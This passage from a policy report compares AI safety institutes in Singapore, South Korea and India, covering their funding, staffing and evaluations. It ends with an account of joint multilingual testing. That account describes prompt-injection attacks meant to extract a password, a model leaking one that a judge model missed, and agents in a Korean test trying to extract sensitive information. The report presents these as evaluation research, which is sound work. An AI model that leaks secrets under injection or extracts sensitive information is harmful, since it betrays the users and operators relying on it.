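Singapore signed several agreements with AI companies in 2026. The largest by value is a memorandum between MDDI and OpenAI, in which OpenAI committed over S$300 million, six times the centre's whole grant. It covers applied AI, talent and wider access to AI, according to IMDA's *Singapore Deepens AI Ecosystem with Global Collaborators to Accelerate Real-World Deployment* (2026). This money is for Singapore's AI industry and is not part of the institute's resources. A partnership with Google is closer to the institute's subject because it includes developing safety benchmarks in several languages and media with IMDA and the benchmarking group MLCommons, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore and Google expand partnership on frontier AI deployment*.

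In June IMDA and Microsoft agreed to work together on evaluation methods, especially for agents and for languages other than English. CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* reports that they also planned a white paper, with the institute, on how governments and infrastructure operators could get access to frontier models. Commenting on Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, IMDA argued that earlier access would let "trusted partners" strengthen their defences. The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* reports that IMDA acknowledged that Microsoft, unlike Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, was not a leading developer of frontier models. But Microsoft sells access to other companies' models through its cloud service, which helps with testing models after release.

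Anthropic signed a memorandum with MDDI on 14 October and promised technical exchanges on evaluating its models. Michael Sellitto, its head of policy for the region, said Singapore did not receive priority access to unreleased models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, had led a US$30 billion funding round for the company in February, so a large state investment evidently does not secure such access. By contrast, the British institute had received Mythos in April.

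More money for the Digital Trust Centre might not have changed this. MDDI, replying to a parliamentary question about an American order to bar foreigners from Anthropic's most capable models, wrote that export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape access, and that Singapore should concentrate on the capable models it could still use. However, Singapore has no published team or budget for evaluating dangerous capabilities that it can cite when it asks a developer for a model.

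### A quick start and an untraceable budget

Designating an existing centre was faster than creating a separate institute, which would also have had to hire some of a small country's few AI safety specialists away from the same universities. A visible budget would not have guaranteed results, as the Japanese case shows.

The drawbacks of this arrangement grow with time. Without a separate budget, outsiders, including members of parliament, cannot tell whether Singapore spends more on AI safety than it did in 2023, whether tests of agents have taken money from research on digital identity, or whether the institute can afford its work. IMDA also has to attract AI companies to Singapore while it speaks for the institute that tests their products, and a published allocation for testing would give some protection if the two aims came into conflict. The grant's renewal in 2027 would be a convenient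 time to introduce one. If the government again announces a single sum for digital trust, spending on AI safety will remain unclear.

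## South Korea since November 2024: an institute inside the research institute ETRI

South Korea created the Korea AI Safety Institute as a new unit of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded laboratory. The institute has built and used its own evaluation tools, which the Japanese institute had not done by late 2025. But very few of the Korean institute's staff test models, and its budget is about as hard to find as that of Singapore's institute.

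### From the Seoul summit to Pangyo

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, President Yoon Suk-yeol announced the plan for an institute. His science minister, Lee Jong-ho, said it would open at ETRI, according to Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). Officials then visited Britain, the United States and Japan to see how their institutes worked.

The science ministry presented its plan for the institute on 18 October. According to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*, the institute would have three research divisions, for policy, evaluation and technology, on one floor of a building in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. ETRI's headquarters are in Daejeon, in central South Korea. The institute opened in Pangyo on 27 November, six months after the summit, with Kim Myung-joo as its first director.

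The three divisions still exist under slightly different names, alongside a support section, according to Korea AISI's *Organization*. The evaluation division classifies risks, develops the framework for judging them, runs the evaluations and builds the infrastructure for them.

The institute focuses on risks that it thinks need to be managed nationally. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* lists examples, including models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight. Work on these risks goes beyond the open-source approach that Japan's Cabinet Office attributed to South Korea, and it requires the kind of specialists that the British institute employs.

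### About thirty researchers, six of them evaluators

The institute opened with slightly fewer staff than planned. The government had intended to start with ten ETRI employees and some secondees from elsewhere, and to recruit about 20 more people from 2025. Asia Business Daily reported that the institute had eight people on opening day.

| Date | People | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 10, plus secondees | ETRI staff planned for the opening |
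| November 2024 | 8 | ETRI staff on assignment at the opening |
| November 2024 | 18 | Staff planned by January 2025 |
| November 2024 | about 30 | Staff planned eventually |
| January 2026 | about 30 | Institute researchers at a workshop |
| September 2026 | 6 | Staff who carry out technical evaluations |

The institute had probably reached its planned size by January 2026. About 30 of its researchers took part in a four-day workshop with American experts that month, according to Korea AISI's *인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026). This attendance figure excludes staff who did not take part, and does not separate permanent staff from secondees or full-time from part-time staff. The institute does not seem to publish a payroll count.

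The figure of six comes from Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026), which compared it with 200 people in Britain and 34 in the United States. That comparison exaggerates the gap with Britain, because 200 is roughly the British institute's whole staff. It would be fairer to compare South Korea's six evaluators with Britain's hundred or more technical staff, or South Korea's 30 or so researchers with Britain's 200 people. Either way, the Korean institute is much smaller, and the difference is greatest in testing.

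If the institute still had about 30 people in September, four out of five worked on something other than evaluation. Some do basic safety research. Others work on policy, which according to Korea AISI's *AI Safety Policy* includes advising companies, assessing the impact of AI technology, building an information system and responding to national security risks.

As part of its policy work, the institute also publishes a quarterly forecast based on a statistical analysis of which words appear together in news about AI safety. The third edition, Korea AISI's *제3차 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발간* (2026), found that "regulation" was the most central term between November 2025 and January 2026, and a group of experts used the results to write three scenarios. In March 2026 the institute released a Korean edition of the 2025 International AI Safety Report, prepared by its own experts. The 2026 edition was already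 out in English, and the institute planned to translate it too, according to Korea AISI's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026). A university or a policy institute could do much of this work, but few other public bodies could test a model.

### A budget known only from its surroundings

No ministry document showing the institute's own annual budget appears to be public. Some secondary accounts put it at 10 to 20 million won a year (roughly US$7,000 to US$14,000), too little to pay one engineer. That figure belongs to a different programme. Asia Business Daily's article on the October 2024 plan gave it as the annual value of the cloud computing vouchers that the government offered companies. The same government committee discussed the institute and the cloud programme on the same day, which is probably how the two became confused.

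In October 2025 Kim said the institute would use "sharply increased funding in 2026" to expand its testing capacity and its partnerships with groups such as the American company Scale AI (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). In September 2026 Edaily still found the institute far behind Britain, the United States and Japan in budget and computing power. If Edaily's comparison used the American institute's reported budget of US$10 million a year, the Korean institute's budget must be well below 14 billion won.

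The closest official figure covers the science ministry's whole programme for AI safety and trust. The ministry planned to spend 27.4 billion won (about US$20 million) on it in 2027, compared with more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure, according to Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports that the second sum is 224 times the first. The safety programme is 0.3% of the ministry's planned budget of 9.43 trillion won.

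The 27.4 billion won is only a rough measure of the institute's resources. It was still a proposal when the National Assembly discussed it in October 2026, and the institute may have to share it with other safety programmes. ETRI may also pay some of the institute's costs from its general funds, which this figure would not include.

In 2026 the government budgeted 9.9 trillion won for AI, three times as much as the year before. The science ministry received 5.1 trillion of this, according to ZDNet Korea's *대한민국 AI 3강 간다"…정부, 10조 프로젝트 공개* (2026). Even if the institute had received the entire 27.4 billion won a year early, that would have been less than 0.3% of the government's AI budget.

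The government could afford to give the institute more money. One project to expand access to computing power cost 2.1 trillion won in 2026. One percent of that is 21 billion won, not much less than the budget for the ministry's whole safety programme the following year. The ministry could also reserve a small part of the new capacity for the institute, which then might not need cash for computing.

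Korea JoongAng Daily's *As Korea dives headfirst into AI growth* found that only two of the government's 533 AI projects in 2026 directly addressed the harms of AI. Both belong to the media regulator, and their combined budget is about 1.4 billion won. The newspaper counted only projects that explicitly mentioned adverse effects. A ministry official, responding about the 2027 budget, said there were more projects if work on safety and reliability was included. The count therefore does not show that the institute received nothing.

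Lee Ju-hee, a member of the ruling party, also criticised the government at the parliamentary audit on 6 October 2026, asking whether it was only speeding up AI development. The ministry said it would announce safety measures in December.

### What ETRI offers and what it costs

Being part of ETRI should help the institute pay its staff properly. In June 2024, the government allowed publicly funded research institutes to spend royalties from their technology on salaries, which effectively removed the cap on researchers' pay. ETRI gained the most from the change. It had earned 101.2 billion won in royalties over three years, according to Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*. That is about 34 billion won a year, more than the science ministry planned to spend on all AI safety and trust in 2027.

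ETRI's president, Bang Seung-chan, said the new rules would help him attract a leading scholar as director. He named Ha Jung-woo, who ran an AI centre at the internet company Naver, as one candidate, but the job went to Kim. Royalties also have to fund the rest of ETRI, and it is unclear whether any have gone to the institute's evaluators.

A science ministry unit without this freedom tried to hire 26 AI specialists as civil servants in 2026 and selected 11. Four of them withdrew, leaving seven, according to iNews24. For 23 of the posts, the normal salary limit was below 100 million won a year, while Korean AI developers with more than 12 years' experience earned about 107 million on average. The safety institute would probably have had similar trouble hiring if the government had placed it inside the ministry under the ordinary pay rules.

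The institute recruits through ETRI's hiring website. It looks for people who have tested language models or tried to break their safeguards, and for experts in safety-critical software, nuclear systems and healthcare, according to Korea AISI's *AISI Career*. Experience in these older fields is useful because engineers there have long had to show that a system is safe before anyone uses it.

Being part of ETRI also makes the institute less independent. ETRI's *Organization* lists it beside ETRI's own AI laboratories, so if the institute tested an ETRI model, it would be judging the work of colleagues. Its separate office in Pangyo puts some distance between them, but ETRI still employs its staff.

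The science ministry has a larger conflict of interest, because it oversees the institute's work and announces its results while also promoting the industry whose models the institute tests. In December 2025 the ministry said that five companies were developing a Korean foundation model, a general model on which others can build products, and that it wanted the model to rank among the world's ten best (MLex, *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development*, 2025). An unfavourable safety report on such a model would embarrass the ministry.

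### Article 12 and the power to test

Article 12 of the AI Basic Act, South Korea's general law on AI, covers the institute (Korea Legislation Research Institute, official English contents list, 2026). The Act came into force on 22 January 2026 (CSET, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025).

The National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024, giving a legal basis to an institute that had opened a month earlier. Under the Act, the institute researches and analyses AI safety risks and works on cooperation, according to Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that the ministry can fine companies that refuse a government inspection or ignore an order to correct a problem, though it has promised a one-year grace period first. There is no sign that the institute itself can use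 these powers to obtain a model.

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, proposed strengthening the institute's role by amending Article 12 to authorise tests of AI systems already in use. The institute would examine models in sectors where mistakes can do serious harm, monitor failures and publish its findings. ITIF argued that this would be a better basis for oversight than the amount of computing power used to train a model, which it considered a poor measure of risk.

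In practice the institute already tests models after release. The amendment would matter more if it also gave the institute access to information that companies keep private, such as records of failures. The institute would also need more evaluators, since six people could not both examine new models and monitor AI in hospitals, banks and power stations.

Another public body, the National Information Society Agency, helps run the Act's rules on "high-impact" AI, which covers uses such as hiring, lending and medicine. This spares the institute some work, but the agency is hardly better staffed. According to 최 (2026), in *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직*, all eight employees assigned to the rules also have other duties, and the agency planned for them to spend about 30% of their time on this work. That would equal two to three full-time staff.

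### The consortium and the case for helping companies

On the day the institute opened, 24 companies, universities and research bodies signed a memorandum of understanding with it and formed the AI Safety Consortium. They agreed to cooperate on policy research, evaluation, and research and development, including jointly building and testing safety frameworks, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. Kim said each member had explained what it could contribute.

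The consortium could be valuable to an institute with few engineers. Companies know how their products fail, and universities can study questions that would occupy the institute's staff for months. In one visible but modest contribution so far, members supplied examples of Korean laws and technical developments for the translated safety report. Neither published account of the signing mentions money or staff from the members, so the 24 organisations should not count as extra capacity in the way secondees would.

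Kim wanted companies to see the institute as a partner, and told reporters at the opening, "We will be a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency." He promised to ensure that Korean AI companies faced no obstacles abroad, and hoped that the AI Basic Act would be compatible with the EU's AI Act. Korea AISI's website, in *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI*, still lists the competitiveness and foreign expansion of Korean companies as one of its purposes.

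His approach has practical advantages. The institute cannot require a company to provide a model, so it depends on goodwill, and a company may be more open with an adviser than with a body that could fine it. Small companies also benefit from help with foreign safety requirements that they could not easily work out alone. The ministry can still enforce the law without the institute.

Because the institute exists partly to help Korean companies sell abroad, it has a reason to keep poor test results private, and its consortium partners may expect it to. Kim could have reduced this concern by committing the institute to publish its evaluations whatever the results.

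### Forty-two models tested, none before release

By August 2026 the institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, none of them before release. The evaluations included tests of the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Money Today's *[Exclusive] Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) attributes this information to the science ministry.

Forty-two models is a lot for such a small team: about two a month since the institute opened, or seven for each of the six evaluators. The evaluators probably relied mostly on automated benchmarks, because probing a single model for dangerous abilities can take several specialists some time. The number of models is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly the institute examined each one.

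The first published evaluation appeared on 29 December 2025. The institute used its own tools to test Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the Korean company Kakao. The ministry announced that the model had scored higher on several safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025).

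The test showed that the institute could carry out an evaluation in-house. It was weaker evidence of Kakao's standing, because both foreign models had been public for well over a year and neither was a frontier model by then. A high benchmark score also does not show that a model will resist a determined attacker.

In August 2026, Kanana was still the only published evaluation that the ministry cited as an example. The ministry argued that South Korea was ahead of other countries in publishing results, and said that Britain had published only two evaluations, both joint projects with the United States. That count is too low, because Britain's institute had published its findings on Mythos in April. The ministry's claim is also weakened by how few of the 42 results the public has seen. Outsiders cannot tell from one favourable report on a Korean model whether the institute selects what it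 publishes; they would need to see the other results.

The institute has also begun work closer to that of its British counterpart. At the January 2026 workshop, specialists from two American national laboratories discussed how AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The institute presented software that automatically generates test prompts on these subjects, a platform for running benchmarks and red-teaming exercises at scale, and tests of agents in isolated environments. It described this work as ongoing research and gave no results for particular models. The participants also visited South Korea's defence research agency. Contact with the agency and the American specialists gives the institute access to weapons expertise that it could hardly afford to employ.

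The institute built a social network used only by AI agents and staged attacks there on five Korean and foreign models. The agents did not act as a group, but some tried to extract sensitive information, according to a Newspim column by the consultant Ha Min-hoe. Kim concluded that testing agents during development was not enough, because they set goals and use tools. The institute also tests agents with Singapore and has agreed to share evaluation methods with Canada.

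The institute still cannot test models before release because South Korea has no legal or institutional channel for developers to hand over unreleased models. The ministry did not tell Money Today whether it would create one. Five leading developers take part in the American institute's pre-release testing.

South Korea cannot force a foreign company to cooperate, but it has more influence over Korean developers. The ministry is backing the five companies building the national foundation model, and could require a safety test before release in return for its support, perhaps without a new law. This would be a sensible place to start because the ministry plans to release the model as open source, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

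## India since January 2025: research projects spread over partner institutions

India announced its AI safety institute on 30 January 2025, two months after South Korea opened its own. By October 2026 the government had still not formally set it up. A government office was instead running a research programme of 13 projects at universities, companies and other organisations. The office had advertised for a director of the institute in May but does not seem to have named one.

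### An announcement without a budget or a director

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, announced the institute at an event in New Delhi that was mainly about computing power and Indian-built AI models. According to the government's press release, Press Information Bureau's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025), the institute would belong to the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet had approved in March 2024 to build up the country's AI industry. The mission would "incubate" the institute under "Safe and Trusted AI", one of its seven "pillars". The institute would do research based on Indian data and suited to the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity.

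The release gave no budget, staffing figure, director or opening date for the institute. Neither did IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), a notice published a day later with much the same wording. Vaishnaw said at the event that India could host the Chinese model DeepSeek on its own servers after security checks, but the release did not mention who would do the checks.

In a parliamentary answer in December 2024, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (2024) reported that it had consulted companies, academics, civil society groups and international bodies about the institute's "framework, scope, and operational model". The consultation evidently left the scope open, because in May 2026 the government listed settling it among the future director's duties.

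### How the hub and the spokes divide the work

In India's hub-and-spoke arrangement, a small central office chooses research topics, pays for projects and monitors them, while partner institutions do the research with their own staff. The office can set the topics because it pays for the projects. Japan's institute also depends on outside researchers, but they work mostly for public institutes with their own budgets and priorities.

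IndiaAI took ten months to choose the projects for its second round of grants. That is not unusual for academic research, but a developer can release several models in that time. The call for proposals, issued on 10 December 2024, covered five themes: watermarking and labelling, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress-testing tools, and deepfake detection. IndiaAI received more than 400 proposals and chose five with the help of a committee, as the Press Information Bureau (2025) announced in October 2025.

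The other eight projects are older than the institute, so they are not evidence of what it has achieved. The government named them in parliament on 20 December 2024, in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024). They involve 11 organisations, including four Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), a defence university in Pune and the government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, which takes part in three of the projects.

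IIT Jodhpur is studying machine unlearning, or making a trained model forget particular data. The National Institute of Technology in Raipur is trying to reduce bias in health-care systems. Civic Data Labs is developing ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit that lets affected people help audit an algorithm. Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, a private university, is working with the telecommunication centre on Track-LLM, a framework for assessing the transparency and risks of large language models.

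In July 2026 Vaishnaw told parliament that the 13 projects also covered AI forensics and the security of generative AI, according to Business Standard's *Govt to support 20 indigenous sovereign AI models under IndiaAI Mission*. Some of this work could produce tools for testing models, but most of it concerns fairness, privacy and explaining a system's decisions. The listed subjects do not include the misuse of AI to make weapons or a model's ability to evade human control.

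### What legally exists

India has no general law on AI, so the institute has no statutory basis like South Korea's Article 12. The IndiaAI Mission is a cabinet-approved programme run by IndiaAI, a division of the Digital India Corporation, which the ministry set up to develop and deploy digital technology.

Official descriptions conflict on whether the institute is already operating. In February 2026 Prime Minister Narendra Modi said in an interview that India had created a "dedicated mechanism" for the responsible use of AI with the institute's "launch" in January 2025, as quoted in EdexLive's *IndiaAI Safety Institute is dedicated mechanism for ethical, safe, and responsible deployment*. A month later the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described the institute as already "working". In July a government release still described it as "being established", according to a summary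 by the exam-preparation site SuperKalam (2026).

In the most recent account, Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, said on 7 October 2026 that the mission would add to its 13 safety projects after the institute's "formal constitution" (Ayush, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*). This implies that the institute had not yet been formally set up. His account is more credible than Modi's "launch", which was an announcement, because he helps to run the programme and his account fits the recruitment notices.

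### Twenty crore rupees out of 10,372

Indian budgets count in crore, and one crore is ten million. The mission's total is 10,371.92 crore rupees over five years, or about US$1.2 billion at the exchange rate of December 2024. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology divided it as follows:

| Part of the mission | Allocation (crore rupees) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
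| Innovation centre, for building Indian models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Finance for start-ups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Data sets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

The government allocated 20.46 crore rupees (about £1.9 million) to the safety pillar over five years, a fifth of what it set aside for overheads. The Japanese institute got roughly the same amount from a single supplementary budget. Spread evenly, the Indian allocation is about 4.1 crore rupees (£380,000) a year, which would pay fewer than three of the British institute's testers at the top of their pay scale.

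The table has no line for the institute. The government published the breakdown six weeks before it announced the institute and may have moved money since, but *India AI Mission* (2026), from the think tank Takshashila Institution, still used the same split in February 2026. The institute may therefore have to share the 20.46 crore with the research projects. The mission could also pay the institute's salaries from overheads.

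The government does not seem to have published the value of each grant. Its list of the five later projects gives each one's theme, title and recipient, but not its funding. If the pillar's whole budget went to the 13 projects, the average grant would be just under 1.6 crore rupees, or about £147,000. The real average is probably lower unless the government has increased the budget, since the same money has to cover any other safety work. A grant of that size can support a few researchers for a few years at an Indian university.

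The annual budgets cover only the mission as a whole. They are well behind the five-year plan, as the Takshashila Institution's figures below show. A revised estimate is the government's updated forecast of the year's spending.

| Fiscal year, from April to March | Figure for the whole mission | Crore rupees |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | Actual spending | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | Original budget | 2,000 |
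| 2025–26 | Revised estimate | 800 |
| 2026–27 | Original budget | 1,000 |

In 2024–25 the mission spent only about a ninth of even its revised estimate. CeRAI's *Announcements on AI in the 2025-26 Union Budget* puts that estimate at about 173 crore, and the 2,000 crore budget for 2025–26 at 1,056% above it. If the mission spends all it expects to in 2025–26 and 2026–27, it will have used about 1,820 crore after three years, less than 18% of its total budget.

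The mission could have paid for a testing team with money it failed to spend, so the institute's lack of money does not come from a general shortage. The cut to the 2025–26 budget alone was ₹1,200 crore, almost 59 times the safety pillar's five-year allocation. However, unspent money in one year does not guarantee salaries in the next.

It is also unclear how long the mission will last. According to the parliamentary answer, it will run for five years, which would end in March 2029 if counted from its approval, but the press release on the institute mentioned a "four-year sunset clause".

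### Advertised posts and no known appointments

No public headcount exists for the institute. The best evidence of its staffing is a series of job advertisements from its host:

| Application deadline (2026) | Post | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January | Assistant manager for the safety pillar | Assess proposals, follow projects, write progress reports |
| 2 June | Director of the institute | Settle its scope, set up partnerships, oversee testing, recruit a team |
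| 21 September | General manager for the safety pillar | Manage its budget and grants, help design and build up the institute |

The assistant manager would help run the grants rather than test models, which suits an office that has to keep 13 projects on schedule. The Digital India Corporation (2026) asked for two years' experience in technology policy and two in managing projects, and offered a temporary post that it could end with a month's notice.

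Digital India Corporation's *Director* lists more ambitious duties. The director is to oversee model evaluations, red teaming and risk assessment for systems "developed and deployed in India", which would include foreign frontier models. The director also has to recruit the researchers, engineers and policy specialists, so the institute evidently did not yet have a full team. The post is contractual, and no appointment seems to be public.

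Three months after the deadline for director applications, Digital India Corporation's job advertisement *General Manager* sought someone to support the institute's "establishment and build-out", including its "institutional design". The government was thus still recruiting people to design the institute twenty months after announcing it. The general manager is also to lead model testing, working with "technical teams and external evaluators", so the mission may intend to contract out some of its testing.

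The institute's host, Digital India Corporation, also employs people in related jobs, who are easy to count as institute staff by mistake. Its August 2026 job advertisement, *AI Safety Researcher*, describes a post that involves looking for security weaknesses in systems that the government's e-governance division was building. This post does not add to the institute's staff.

### The 2025 guidelines and the Delhi summit

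The institute's formal role grew before it had anyone to do the work. On 5 November 2025 the government released its AI Governance Guidelines, a voluntary national framework that placed the institute beside two new bodies. A group of ministries, now called the AI Governance and Economic Group, was to coordinate policy, and an expert committee was to advise on technology and policy. The institute is the technical body of the three. The director's duties give the fullest idea of its role: developing tools and standards for AI safety, commissioning Indian research, overseeing tests, warning the government about new risks and representing India abroad.

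The ministry set up the coordinating group and the expert committee in April 2026, according to Mint's *AI governance*. It could do so fairly easily, since officials and experts can sit on a committee alongside their existing jobs. The ministry had not finished setting up the third body, an institute that tests models, which needs its own staff and equipment.

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. It cost the government Rs 65 crore, a minister told parliament, according to The Tribune's *Rs 65 crore spent on India AI Impact Summit*. That is more than three times the safety pillar's five-year allocation. The comparison shows that the government could find such a sum for an event with a fixed date, but it does not prove that the government valued the summit three times as much as safety research, because a summit has other purposes, including attracting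 investment.

The International Network, which did not include India, issued a document on evaluation that week in Delhi. Shrivastava argued in October that China and the United States should not settle AI safety rules without India. A working institute would give India more to contribute to such talks and an obvious body to represent it in the network.

### Local expertise without a testing team

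Spreading the work out makes sense because India's harms from AI vary with language, caste, region and income, and no single office in New Delhi could know them all. Before the institute was announced, Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* recommended a hub-and-spoke model so that the institute could identify harms within the country's social and linguistic context. It also recommended that the institute advise policymakers and companies rather than only test systems and set standards.

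The design is also cheap, because researchers keep their university posts and projects can use existing laboratories and students. The government therefore does not have to match what AI companies pay. If one project fails, the other 12 can continue. A network of universities is probably better than a central laboratory for studying bias in Indian hospitals or detecting fake recordings in Indian languages.

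It has not yet given India a shared way to test models. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said at the same event as Shrivastava that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark till date". This may be too sweeping, since *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, an opinion piece in Hindustan Times six days earlier, said work on Indian benchmarks was under way. But the piece added that a benchmark's usefulness depends on the institution able to test against it. It argued that India had no body dedicated to independent testing of the models released to its users, and that the armed forces should not have to rely on a supplier's own tests.

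This objection is right about frontier models. Thirteen grant holders with different subjects, employers and deadlines cannot act as a single testing team, and a developer would be unlikely to send an unreleased model to all of them. A university may build an excellent tool for stress testing, but someone has to run it on each new model, compare the results and tell the government when they are bad.

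India could meet the objection without giving up the spokes. A hub of ten or 15 testers could use the universities' tools and call on their specialists. Computing power should not be an obstacle. The mission has arranged access to more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train and run AI models, at an average of nearly 115 rupees per processor-hour, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days*. At that price, one crore rupees buys about 87,000 processor-hours.

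Such a team could start with Indian models even if no foreign developer cooperated. The mission has chosen to support 20 proposals for Indian models and could ask for early access in return. It would then be paying both the developers and their examiner, whose director reports to the mission's leadership. Publishing the results would reduce the temptation to overlook bad ones.

This gap matters more because the government plans to regulate AI. In October 2026 Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI rules within 30 days, and said the rules would have to rely on technical solutions as well as law, with industry doing most of the work. Companies would then largely check themselves, and the government would need engineers of its own to tell whether they were doing so properly.

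## Joint tests by the institutes, November 2024 to 2026

Small institutes can test more if they divide the work. Between late 2024 and July 2025, the International Network organised three joint testing exercises, in which several institutes designed a test together and ran it on the same models. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Australia took part in the second and third exercises. India does not belong to the network and did not take part in any of them.

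The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise, a short trial, before the network's founding meeting in November 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1, a model anyone can download, on academic knowledge, several languages, and whether it invented details not in a supplied text.

The next two exercises were much larger. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) covers the second, and *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the third, which dealt with AI agents. Both reports first appeared in mid-2025. In the table, a judge model is a language model that grades another model's answers.

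| | Second exercise: languages | Third exercise: fraud and data leaks | Third exercise: cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two, unnamed | Two open models, unnamed |
| Languages | 10 | 9 | No comparison of languages |
| Size | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language | 119 tasks, ten attempts at each |
| Scoring | One judge model, then people | Two judge models and people | Whether the agent found a hidden piece of text |
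| Main result for the two models | 85% and 74% of answers acceptable | 46% and 23% of tasks passed | 68% and 57% solved on the easier set, 11% and 8% on the harder |

Both reports list nine participants: the four Asia-Pacific members, Britain, Canada, France, Kenya and the EU. But the Japan AI Safety Institute counts ten countries in a notice. Australia took part before it had an institute, through its industry department and researchers at Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO.

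Accounts of who led the second exercise differ. Vij and colleagues credit Singapore, but the Japanese team's chapter in the same report says that Japan and Singapore led the language tests together. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) also names Britain as a leader, possibly because a separate cybersecurity evaluation was going on at the same time. In the third exercise, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks.

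### The second exercise, step by step

The institutes began by choosing 400 existing prompts from the benchmarking group MLCommons, 48 from a Japanese set by NII, and 251 from a set by Meta. The first two sets cover privacy, crime and intellectual property. Meta's prompts are attempts at prompt injection, in which a user tries to make a model ignore its instructions, for example so that it reveals a password.

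The institutes then had to translate the English prompts into nine other languages. Japan translated the NII set for everyone and supplied Japanese versions of the other two. Canada translated prompts into Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu by machine, and a native speaker corrected the results. The Cantonese needed heavy correction because the software kept switching to Mandarin.

Small translation errors changed the test. In Malay, a request to "forge" someone's handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds more innocent. Vij and colleagues count over 6,000 newly translated prompts, which is about right for nine full sets. But Canada translated only 148 prompts into Cantonese and 248 into Farsi, so the real number may be lower.

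Singapore then did most of the work of running the models. Its staff tried different settings, loaded the prompts into their tool Moonshot and ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems to see whether a different computing environment changed the results. Singapore ran the English test three times and the Japanese test twice as a check, but the published results come from a single run per language.

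Human annotation probably took the most time. Two models answering 699 prompts produce 1,398 answers per language. An annotator had to decide whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and explain any disagreement with the judge model. At an assumed two minutes per answer, one person would need about 47 hours to annotate one language once. Farsi, Cantonese and Telugu each had a single annotator. South Korea had four reviewers, who often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again.

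Finally, the institutes checked how reliable the judge model was. Its ratings differed from people's on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu answers and 10.6% of Mandarin answers. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful advice. In one French test, a model's answer refused to reveal the password but added that it was not "Delta012", which was the password. The judge model classified the password as not revealed.

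The judge saved little work in the Japanese team's test. The team reviewed 400 answers from one model to the MLCommons prompts. Human annotators found 81 of them unacceptable, but the judge had accepted 40 of those. It never rejected an answer that the annotators accepted, so an institute could rely on its rejections but would still have to read the 359 answers it accepted. The judge may be less accurate than these figures suggest, because the annotators could see its verdicts before giving their own.

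### Gaps between languages and errors in measuring them

Scores in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English, but the gap was much wider for prompt injection. In the Japanese team's own tests, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. In South Korea's comparison, 98 attacks worked only in Korean and 29 only in English. A developer that tests its safeguards only in English would miss most of these weaknesses, so the institutes' findings were useful even though the models were already public.

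Both models handled privacy worse in English than in some other languages, and the average safety gap between English and French was only about one percentage point.

Some answers appeared safe only because the models lacked the ability to understand or answer the question. One model passed a test in French because it failed to decode a disguised question it was supposed to avoid. In Telugu, annotators marked many answers as harmless because they were unrelated to the question, and one model replied in English more than 75% of the time. Copyright law also complicated one test, which checked whether a model would respect the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright had expired in 2016 in Canada, where the Cantonese annotator worked.

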